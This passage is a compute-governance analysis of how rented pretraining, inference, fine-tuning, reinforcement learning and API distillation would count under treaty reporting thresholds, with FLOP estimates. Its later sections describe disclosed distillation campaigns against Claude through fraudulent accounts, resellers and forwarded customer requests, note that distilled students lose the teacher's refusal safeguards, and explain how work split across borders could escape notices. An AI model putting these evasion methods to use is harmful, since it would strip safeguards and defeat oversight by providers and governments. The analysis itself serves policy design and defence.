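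A provider may not know its customer's utilisation or number format, but it can calculate a ceiling on the customer's compute from the chips and hours it bills for. A 90-day lease of the reference cluster allows at most 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. Both figures assume 100% utilisation, which is impossible in practice. The ceiling is useful because the only other figure available is usually the one the developer reports. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has set up an independent technical check on reported training totals.

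### Why lasting weights matter

When a pretraining lease ends, the customer has a new set of weights. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight, which fits on a one-terabyte drive. Nine H100s have enough memory to hold it, though an operator would probably use sixteen to leave room for users' requests. The customer could train the model on 758 rented chips and then keep running it on about 2% as many. The customer could also give copies to its own government or to anyone else.

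The best reason to treat pretraining as the larger transfer is that the rental changes what the customer can do after it ends, and the host cannot reverse that change.

The weights lose value over time. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a competitor could match a model trained with 10^24 FLOP a year later using a third of the compute. But a state can keep using the old model for tasks that don't need a newer one, such as translating documents or searching video.

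Cutting the customer off is also of limited use against pretraining, because developers save copies of the weights at intervals so that a fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. If the host stops a 39-day run on day 30, a customer that has copied out the latest version has a model with about three-quarters of its planned training, and can finish training it elsewhere. A cutoff could also have come late under the 2024 US proposal, which would have given providers fifteen days to report a training run. The reference cluster does about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP in that time.

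Contracts can slow the host down further. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) describes a lease that gives Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the use of roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips. The investment site InterCapital reports that either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. If all the chips were H100s running at 40% utilisation, they would perform nearly 7 × 10^26 FLOP during the notice period. A treaty that relies on the host to stop a customer would need to let the host override ordinary notice clauses.

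### Inference on the reference cluster

Now suppose the customer loads a finished model with 37 billion active parameters onto the same 758 chips and serves it to users. Inference takes about 2 × active parameters for each token, so:

- tokens per second = peak speed × utilisation ÷ (2 × active parameters)

Utilisation is usually lower in inference than in training. To generate the next token, a chip has to read the weights it needs from memory, and an H100 could do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Operators batch requests so that each read of the weights serves all the requests in the batch, but users expect quick replies, which limits how long a request can wait for others to join it. At 10% utilisation, the cluster handles about a million tokens per second, or 88 billion a day.

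That figure covers both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. Reading is more efficient because the chips can process a whole prompt at once, so a service that mostly summarises long documents might do better than 10%. But the estimate leaves out the extra work that very long texts need, and it assumes enough demand to keep the cluster equally busy day and night.

The number of tokens the cluster handles is proportional to utilisation. At 5% it handles 44 billion tokens a day, and at 20% it handles 175 billion. Keeping utilisation at 10% but switching to 8-bit numbers also gives 175 billion. If the model has ten times as many active parameters, the cluster handles a tenth as many tokens.

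Estimates of this kind also go out of date quickly. *Data Insights*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If those rates held, a fixed amount of chip capacity would handle about 1.8 times as many tokens each year as the year before. A treaty threshold in tokens would therefore need revising more often than one in TPP.

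On these assumptions, inference uses about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP a day, a quarter of the figure for pretraining. The entire gap comes from lower utilisation, since the customer occupies the same chips for the same time. The rent is probably the same too. After about 170 days, the model would have handled as many tokens as DeepSeek used to train it. The amount of computation is a poor reason to exempt inference from a notification duty.

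### The case for treating inference as a smaller transfer

The other two questions do favour leaving inference out. At the end of an inference lease, the customer has the outputs and any weights it brought, but no new model. If the host shuts off the chips, the service stops at once, and the customer has no half-finished product to take away.

A further argument is that most inference is ordinary business. Around one billion people use OpenAI's products, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, for jobs such as coding and accounting. Notices about all of this inference would make the few important ones hard to find and would give foreign governments a lot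 of commercial information.

These arguments are reasonable but have limits. Some outputs last, since a customer can keep the software a model writes or use its answers to train another model. A provider's power to cut off service is also weaker when the customer holds the weights, because the customer can load them onto another provider's chips and might be running again within hours. That power is strongest when the customer relies on one provider for a large amount of capacity that no other provider has free.

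The point about civilian use mainly supports a high threshold. A duty that began at the size of the reference cluster would exempt nearly all small businesses, whatever they ran. It would still apply to a popular foreign chatbot, and the parties would have to decide whether they wanted to know about such use.

### How rented inference frees chips for training

Heim and Egan's warning about customers who send small jobs abroad to free their own chips applies more strongly to large-scale inference. A company might own a cluster identical to the reference cluster and need all of it to serve its users. To train a new model with 10^24 FLOP, it could rent a second identical cluster abroad for 39 days. It could then train on the rented chips and keep serving users from its own, or move its users to the rented chips and train at home.

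The company gets the same weights on the same day in both cases, but a duty limited to training would require a notice only in the first.

The second arrangement may suit the company better. Its unfinished model stays on its own machines, and the foreign host can't stop the training directly. If the host cuts off the rented chips, the company can keep training on its own machines, but then it can't use those machines to serve its users. The main drawback is that the company must put its finished model on foreign machines.

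The argument holds only if the company is moving work that its own chips would otherwise have done. If it rents chips abroad to serve users it would otherwise have turned away, it frees none of its own. Its own chips must also be good enough to train on, with sufficient memory and fast links between them. Older chips that serve a chatbot well might be of little use for pretraining, in which case renting a thousand chips frees much less than a thousand chips' worth of training.

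Large developers seem able to reschedule work and move it between chips. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). It has also built software that assigns workloads to different kinds of chips across several cloud providers, according to its share prospectus, as described in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Its lease of 220,000 chips covers both training and inference, so even an honest customer could not label the contract as only one or the other.

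Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may lack operational control over those chips and so be unable to switch them to research. Moving this inference abroad would free chips for the cloud company, which might or might not rent them to the developer.

A developer that rents chips for inference can free at most the chips it already uses for inference, so the split of its compute between inference and research and development (R&D) gives an upper limit. Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Its figures for Anthropic rest on press reports, and it calls them somewhat speculative. Those for the Chinese companies come from their share-offering documents. The last column divides inference spending by R&D spending to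 show how much R&D compute could grow if the developer moved all its inference to newly rented chips and used the old ones for R&D, assuming that chips for both purposes cost the same.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Largest possible gain in R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 66% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 27% |
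| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

OpenAI's limit was higher. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, so moving all its inference elsewhere could have doubled its research compute. In 2024, R&D used more compute than inference.

In 2025, the chips freed by moving inference elsewhere would have made little difference to Z.ai and a moderate difference to MiniMax. The argument about freed chips is weaker for small customers, which have little inference to move, and becomes stronger as a developer gains users. An exemption for inference would therefore most benefit the developers with the largest services, which are also the ones best able to train a powerful model.

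More recent figures are harder to use. Kahn gives Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026 as $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for R&D computing and infrastructure, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts the total for both below Kahn's R&D figure alone. The $9.7 billion may include research costs other than compute, so it would be unsafe to use it to calculate the split between serving customers and R&D compute.

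Across the wider market, the balance has moved from training towards inference. The consultancy Futurum estimated in April 2026 that training had fallen from 73.9% of spending on infrastructure for AI platforms in 2022 to 41.4% in 2025. These shares measure spending rather than FLOP, and the buyers include many companies that never train a large model. Epoch AI thinks the top five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

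Developers use most of their R&D compute for experiments and other work leading up to the final training run, as Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains. Freed chips could therefore speed up a developer's research without any single run reaching a FLOP threshold. A treaty that required notice only of large runs would not reveal this speedup, even if every developer reported honestly.

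### Military and intelligence work

A treaty's drafters may also be worried about inference itself. Heim and Egan list military modernisation, domestic surveillance and intelligence operations among the uses of American compute that they want to prevent. Their customer-identification scheme is meant to cover large-scale deployment of models as well as development. Publicly documented cases of these uses on rented chips are hard to find, so the argument rests mostly on what the hardware could do.

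Suppose an intelligence agency wants to translate and summarise intercepted messages, at 1,000 tokens per message. The reference cluster processes 88 billion tokens a day, so it could handle 88 million messages a day. The agency needs no new model for this, and it may not care that inference leaves it with only outputs and no weights. Much of the value of an intercepted message lies in reading it promptly, so the lack of weights doesn't make the transfer small for this customer.

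In practice, though, few agencies would send secret intercepts to a data centre in a rival's territory, because the host might find a way to read them and could shut off the service in a crisis. A commercial data centre in a friendly or neutral country is a more plausible choice, particularly for less sensitive material such as public social media posts.

A cautious state could avoid the risk by renting foreign chips for its civilian chatbots and keeping its own for the secret work. An inspector who looked at every request to the rented chips would find only harmless jobs, so the parties would have to count the rented capacity to detect the shift.

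## Judging fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A customer that downloads an open-weight model and trains it further ends the lease with new weights, as it would after pretraining. The computation required varies far more than for pretraining, from a few minutes to several months on the reference cluster, depending on the method and the amount of data.

### Fine-tuning with all the weights or a few

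Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, using examples such as questions paired with good answers. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens of examples takes about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would finish in under two hours and cost about $60 to rent at $2 per chip-hour. The reference cluster would take just over two minutes. The lowest training threshold in the draft treaties, 10^22 FLOP, is about 240 times the compute used in this example.

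Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning because the developer freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones. For example, if a table in the model has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights. LoRA trains two smaller tables, one of 8,192 by 16 and the other of 16 by 8,192, and adds their product to the original. Together, the smaller tables contain about 262,000 weights, or 0.4% as many as the original.

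LoRA saves much more memory than arithmetic. Every token still passes through the whole model, and the backward pass still computes derivatives through every layer. The chips skip only the derivatives for the frozen weights, so the arithmetic falls from 6 FLOP per weight per token to about 4, or 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP in the example. But the frozen weights take up only 2 bytes each instead of 16, so the job needs roughly two or three H100s rather than at least fourteen. Smaller models need even less hardware. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), each LoRA run on a model with 0.6 billion weights took 8 to 24 hours on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. Even at full speed, that chip could do only about 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP in 24 hours.

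Some fine-tuning uses much more compute. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the company Prime Intellect built on an open base model. Before any reinforcement learning, the company fine-tuned the base model on about 217 billion tokens of worked solutions and conversations. The model has 12 billion active weights, so this fine-tuning comes to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to need approval under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A blanket exemption for fine-tuning would cover both a $60 job and one that uses nearly 400 times as much compute.

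### One step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training material. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied the method at Meta using maths problems. One step of their standard set-up works like this:

1. **Generate.** The model writes 16 answers to each of 48 problems, 768 in all, with up to about 14,000 tokens of reasoning and solution in each.
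2. **Score.** A program checks each final answer and gives it +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
3. **Update.** The chips compare each score with the average for the same problem, run the forward and backward passes over the answers, and adjust the weights to make better-than-average answers more likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers to a problem are right, the average score is −0.5. Each right answer is 1.5 above the average and each wrong one is 0.5 below it, so the update pushes hardest towards the right answers. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the scores are all the same and the model learns nothing from that problem, although the chips have done just as much work to generate the answers. The new weights then go to the chips that generate answers, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

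Generation, which is ordinary inference, often takes up most of a reinforcement learning step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generation took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the step's time. In the paper's own test, which used shorter answers, generation took 49%, rising to 58% with longer reasoning.

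Generation's share of the time can vary between stages of the same project. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives figures for two models, with 8 billion and 30 billion weights. Generation took 37% and 23% of the time in a first stage that used little compute, but 81% and 87% in a second stage with longer answers. The larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the clock time.

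These are shares of time, and the shares of FLOP can be very different. Training on a token takes three times as many FLOP as generating it. If the developer trains once on every answer, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP. If it discards three answers out of four and trains once on the rest, generation accounts for 57%. A job that is mostly inference when measured in chip-hours can therefore be mostly training when measured in FLOP.

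Estimating the FLOP from outside is also difficult. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open model, says that post-training normally makes poor use of the hardware because the chips spend time generating text, synchronising and evaluating. One step of INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning occupied 480 Nvidia H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s, for about 1,500 seconds. At peak speed they would have done 7.1 × 10^20 FLOP. The usual token formula gives at most 2.6 × 10^19, which assumes that all 4,096 answers in the batch reached the maximum length. The formula leaves out discarded answers and the extra work for very long texts, so the true figure is probably between the two. A host that knows only the chip-hours could easily overstate the computation tenfold.

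### What published runs cost and gained

INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion weights, of which 12 billion are active, and started from GLM-4.5-Air, a base model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. During reinforcement learning, 352 chips (73%) generated answers and 128 updated the weights. The whole project, including fine-tuning and trial runs, used 512 H200s over two months. The reference cluster could supply the same chip-hours in about 40 days.

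Senghaas and colleagues compare INTELLECT-3 with Z.ai's own version of the same base model. INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0% against 82.0% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 69.3% against 61.5% on a coding test, but led by only about one point on a set of hard science questions. The comparison doesn't measure the full gain from the base model, because Z.ai had also post-trained its version. INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when the run ended. The cluster totaled about 8.1 million TPP, so the whole project would have fitted under the American threshold of 12 million.

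Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights for much longer than usual, using 100,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s. In their standard set-up, 64 of 80 chips generated answers and 16 updated the weights. Assuming 10% utilisation, the 100,000-hour run would have used about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10^23. The reference cluster could do that much computation in two weeks.

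The long run also gives an idea of how quickly the returns diminish. Khatri and colleagues fit the share of problems solved with an S-shaped curve:

- share of the possible gain achieved = 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute used, C_mid is the amount that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B was about 1.7 for the long training run, so doubling the compute from C_mid raises the share of the possible gain from 50% to 76%, and doubling it again raises it to 91%. The model levelled off at about 65% of the test problems solved. A larger model passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A customer with a weak base model can't make up for it just by renting more chips, so what a rental is worth depends partly on the quality of the models that anyone can download.

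Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger model. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. It trained the model further on code and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. On Cursor's own benchmark, drawn from its engineers' work, the score rose from 36.0 to 61.3. The gain on a public benchmark of software fixes is less clear and may be small. Cursor measured 73.7 for its model and 65.1 for Kimi, but Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi using its own set-up.

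The media and information company Thomson Reuters had a similar result with less hardware. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers improved an open Qwen model with 397 billion weights, using at most 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The final run took three weeks and cost under $450,000. The average score across their tests rose from 73.0 to 78.5. Legal work improved greatly, but coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9. The researchers put the total cost of development at about $40 million, most of it for reusable research, engineering and experiments. The rent for a final run can thus be a small part of what a customer must spend to get this far.

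Reinforcement learning's share of compute varies widely between projects. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. CantoneseLLM v2's main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 chip-hours, while its continued pretraining, fine-tuning and preference tuning took 327 combined. By contrast, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 chip-hours of reinforcement learning and about 17,205 of fine-tuning for an Indian model.

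*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) has some evidence that the share of compute spent on reinforcement learning should grow with scale. The best share rose from about 20% of total compute for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. These models are tiny, and results near the best split were almost equally good, so the percentages may not carry over to large models. Still, a duty limited to pretraining would miss a part of development that seems to be growing.

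### Generating in one country and updating in another

The chips that generate answers don't need to be near the chips that update the weights. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes an earlier Prime Intellect model trained on answers that scattered machines generated using weights at least two steps old. Khatri and colleagues found that allowing a lag of up to eight steps worked best in their set-up. At INTELLECT-3's pace of 25 minutes per step, eight steps take more than three hours.

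Cursor used this separation commercially to train Composer 2. A partner company, Fireworks AI, ran the generation on clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. After each step, Cursor uploaded the changes in the weights to shared cloud storage, and each generation cluster downloaded them. The model has a trillion weights, but each update changes them only slightly, so the changes compressed to a few gigabytes.

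Suppose a company divided a training job the size of INTELLECT-3's in the same way, updating weights on 128 chips at home and renting 352 abroad to generate answers. The foreign chips would run no backward passes, so under a reporting duty limited to training, their host would probably have nothing to report, even though it supplied nearly three-quarters of the chips for the run. These chips would contribute to training more directly than chips rented abroad to serve users and free domestic chips for training, because their outputs would be used directly to update the weights.

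Limits on network speed might not prevent this. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest giving groups of chips enough outside bandwidth for text but too little for the gradients that chips exchange in distributed training. They focus on pretraining and accept that an agreement might later have to cover post-training or inference. Sending 5 gigabytes of weight changes every 25 minutes takes about 27 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a modest home connection, so a limit would have to be very tight to interfere with it.

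Under this arrangement, the foreign host's chips hold a nearly current copy of the unfinished model, so a developer that feared theft might keep generation in its own country.

A treaty should count generation as part of training whenever the outputs are used to update a model, wherever the chips are. A provider of raw computing capacity may need its customers to declare this use.

### Which computation to count

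The treaty also has to specify how to treat the computation that went into the base model. It could count only the new computation, add the two together, or compare the new computation with a share of the base model's. The table applies each method to three imaginary jobs. The threshold is 10^24 FLOP for the first two methods and one third of the base model's computation, as in the European guidelines, for the last. The jobs use two base models, both free to download and pretrained on 15 trillion tokens.

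| Job | Base compute | New compute | New only | Base plus new | One third of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^19 | No notice | Notice | No notice |
| Reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-weight model | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 | No notice | Notice | Notice |
| Reinforcement learning on a 70-billion-weight model | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 | Notice | Notice | No notice |

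**Adding the base model's pretraining compute** makes the $60 job notifiable, along with every other modification of a model whose pretraining was already over the threshold. It also credits the host with compute it didn't supply, since the customer could have downloaded the base model without renting anything. The notices would then add up to more compute than was actually used. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Composer 2.5 starts from the same version of Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2 did, so notices for both would count Moonshot's pretraining twice.

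A duty to report rentals concerns what the customer gained from the rental, which favors leaving out the compute used to pretrain the base model. The best argument for including it is that the total better indicates what the finished model can do, but that matters for a rule about dangerous models. The answer might change if the base model were secret and the host let the customer take away a complete tuned copy, because the customer would then also gain the benefit of the pretraining. Even then, reporting a model transfer would be clearer than adding the pretraining FLOP to a compute notice.

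**Using a share of the base model's compute** as the test favours customers who start from a stronger model. In the table, the job on the larger model uses five times as much new compute as the job on the smaller model, but only the smaller job needs a notice. The test still catches very heavy modification. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive's estimate that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base. By that estimate, Cursor added about three times the base model's compute, or about nine times the European limit.

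**Counting only new computation** fits a rental notice best, because it measures what the host supplied. The main objection is that a small amount of new computation on a strong free model can produce a very capable one. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists fine-tuning and the reuse of parts of existing models among the ways to reach frontier abilities below a training threshold. This weakens any rule that uses FLOP to judge how dangerous a model is, but it matters less for a rental notice, because a notice about a $60 job would do little about a model that anyone can already download.

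A rule that adds up successive training runs on the same model may still be too narrow. Composer 2.5 did not start from Composer 2's weights, so the rule would count Cursor's training of the two models separately, even if one host supplied the chips for both. Adding up each customer's work over a fixed period avoids this problem.

Failed runs also matter, because a customer that reported only the computation behind its final weights could considerably understate its use of the rented chips. The reinforcement learning stage of CantoneseLLM v2 took 2,472 chip-hours including failed attempts, 46% more than the successful work alone. The Indian model's published figures exclude tests, retries and discarded runs.

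### Who keeps the tuned weights

In managed fine-tuning, the provider can usually calculate the size of the job from the model, the number of tokens and the method. If the provider keeps the tuned weights, as Bedrock does, the customer gets something close to API access to a customised model, and a small job transfers very little that lasts.

If the customer can download the fine-tuned weights, their value depends on whether the base model is open. A LoRA file for a 70-billion-weight model might be about half a gigabyte, and it must be combined with the base model to work. If the base model is open, the customer can do this and run the complete tuned model on any suitable chips, but if it is secret, the file is of little use without the provider's system. A rule should therefore depend on whether the customer can run the tuned model elsewhere, because a rule based only on whether the customer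 can download "weights" would treat these cases alike.

Some services combine both forms. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot says that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks' hosted platform for reinforcement learning and inference. Cursor ran its own training software and updated the weights, while Fireworks generated the answers. If Fireworks reported only its own part, its notice would describe only inference, so the treaty would need to make the customer or one of the providers responsible for reporting the whole job.

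When a customer rents raw capacity, the customer keeps the weights, and the host has to judge the size of the job mainly from the number of chips and the length of the rental. For a small fine-tuning job, those figures will be far below any sensible threshold. For a run like INTELLECT-3, the host could report that the customer rented hundreds of chips for two months, but it would need the customer's help to say how much of that time went into training.

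## Judging API access used to train another model

An API customer never holds the provider's weights, but it can train its own model on the answers of the provider's stronger model, a technique called distillation. The provider may log every request without knowing that the customer is using the answers for training.

### How one model learns from another's answers

Researchers call the strong model the teacher and the new one the student. Distillation through an API has four steps:

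1. **Choose prompts.** The developer picks tasks that it wants the student to do well, such as fixing faults in software. It can write the tasks, take them from its own users or ask the teacher to invent them.
2. **Collect answers.** A program sends the prompts through the API and saves the replies, with any reasoning that the provider lets customers see.
3. **Filter.** The developer throws out bad answers, such as code that fails its tests.
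4. **Train.** The student runs forward and backward passes over the saved text, and each update makes the teacher's next token more likely, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

The last step is ordinary fine-tuning. The teacher can also score the student's own attempts, and the scores can then be used for reinforcement learning.

"Distillation" originally had a narrower meaning, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. The student model learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. An API customer usually gets little more than the text, so today's practice is closer to buying synthetic data. RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* lists well-known public datasets. Stanford Alpaca, an early one from 2023, had about 10 million tokens.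 OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has about 10 billion tokens from 1.2 million prompts, or more than 8,000 tokens per prompt.

### What carries over to the student

*The Distillation Game* (2026) describes fine-tuning an open model with 3 billion weights on step-by-step solutions by three commercial models. The open model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, depending on which commercial model wrote the solutions. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3%, so the model learned far more from the steps than from the answers. The initial score was probably so low partly because the model was not answering in the required format, so some of the gain may come from learning that format.

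On MATH, a harder set, the gain was much smaller. The student scored 11% when trained on plain questions and answers, and 12% to 16% when trained on the commercial models' solutions. A small student can evidently learn a method for easy problems without becoming good at difficult ones.

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) reviews research finding that reinforcement learning mostly improves what a base model can already do, whereas distillation can add new reasoning. If so, distillation can get a weak model past the performance limit that Khatri and colleagues found when they kept adding compute to one.

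In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that its own research found distillation could greatly improve a student model at coding, reasoning and using tools. A distilled model could also help someone acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even if the collected answers contained little about either. One plausible explanation is that the student learns to reason better and applies this to facts it learned in pretraining. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the model that others are copying, so outside replication would be valuable.

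A student model doesn't inherit its teacher's safeguards. For example, a model trained on Claude's coding answers gets neither Claude's training to refuse certain requests nor the other checks Anthropic runs around Claude. The student also needs a decent base model of its own, and the most capable teacher isn't always the best one, as Latent Space points out.

### The campaigns that developers have disclosed

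In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which generated over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, mainly about coding and tool use. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges included requests for Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, which is the judging role in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

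Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It says the developers gained access through resellers and accounts with false identities. It used network addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies to identify them with what it calls high confidence, but it described that evidence only in outline.

In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, had used nearly 25,000 accounts. It said the accounts had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic's September report put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

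OpenAI told the House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek kept trying to distil its models. Most such activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia (Caixin Global, *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, 2026). In September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). According to Anthropic, Google published a tracker of distillation threats earlier in the year.

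The same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

Two of the methods in Anthropic's September report matter most for a treaty. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. A single request could therefore both serve a customer and supply training data. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data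 vendors. It could have trained its model without sending Claude any requests, in which case a record of who bought API access would not include it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases much harder to stop than direct extraction.

### How little compute the campaigns used

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size or the length of the exchanges, so any estimate of the compute needs assumptions. Suppose that each of the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure had 2,000 tokens, counting both the request and the answer, and that the model had 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3:

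- tokens = 16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion
- FLOP = 2 × 37 billion × 32 billion ≈ 2.4 × 10^21

This is about a quarter of 10^22 FLOP, the lowest training threshold in the draft treaties. The reference cluster, running inference at 10% utilisation, would produce that many tokens in about nine hours. Renting the cluster for that long would cost roughly $13,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

Applying the same assumptions to the individual campaigns that Anthropic disclosed gives the following estimates.

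| Company | Period or disclosure | Exchanges | Estimated FLOP | Time on the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | 150,000 | 2.2 × 10^19 | 5 minutes |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | 3.4 million | 5.0 × 10^20 | 2 hours |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | 13 million | 1.9 × 10^21 | 7 hours |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | 400,000 | 5.9 × 10^19 | 13 minutes |
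| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | 2.2 × 10^22 | 3.4 days |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 3.4 × 10^21 | 13 hours |
| Z.ai | 17 days, June–July 2026 | 3.4 million | 5.0 × 10^20 | 2 hours |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | 1.8 × 10^21 | 7 hours |

Only Alibaba's campaign exceeds 10^22 FLOP, and that threshold applies to training runs rather than to answering requests.

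The assumptions may well be too low. Long coding sessions can use tens of thousands of tokens, and Claude may be much larger than 37 billion active parameters. If the exchanges were ten times as long, the February total would be 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. If the model were also ten times as large, the total would be 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or about five weeks on the reference cluster.

A capacity threshold would probably miss the campaigns too. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At 2,000 tokens each, that would keep about 52 H100s busy, or 7% of the American threshold of 12 million TPP. A model ten times as large would need about 520, still below the threshold. If the exchanges were also longer, the total would exceed the threshold, but the traffic came from more than 3,500 accounts. Under the original assumptions, the average account would have used less than 2% of one chip.

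Training the student on the answers takes more compute than generating them. One pass over all 32 billion tokens with a student of 37 billion active parameters takes about 7.1 × 10^21 FLOP, which the reference cluster can do in under seven hours at 40% utilisation. Generation and training together take 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP, just below the draft treaty's reporting threshold.

This weakens Anthropic's argument that restricting chips also restricts distillation because distillation at scale requires advanced chips. A developer needs many chips to pretrain a strong student model and to run long reinforcement learning. But learning from 32 billion tokens of Claude's answers requires so few that export controls could hardly prevent it.

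### How much the accused companies gained

According to the US government, the companies gained a great deal. The three agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of data acquired by distillation. In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

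The agencies' advisory has at least one problem with dates. It says that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek released R1 in January of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but in that case the period is wrong.

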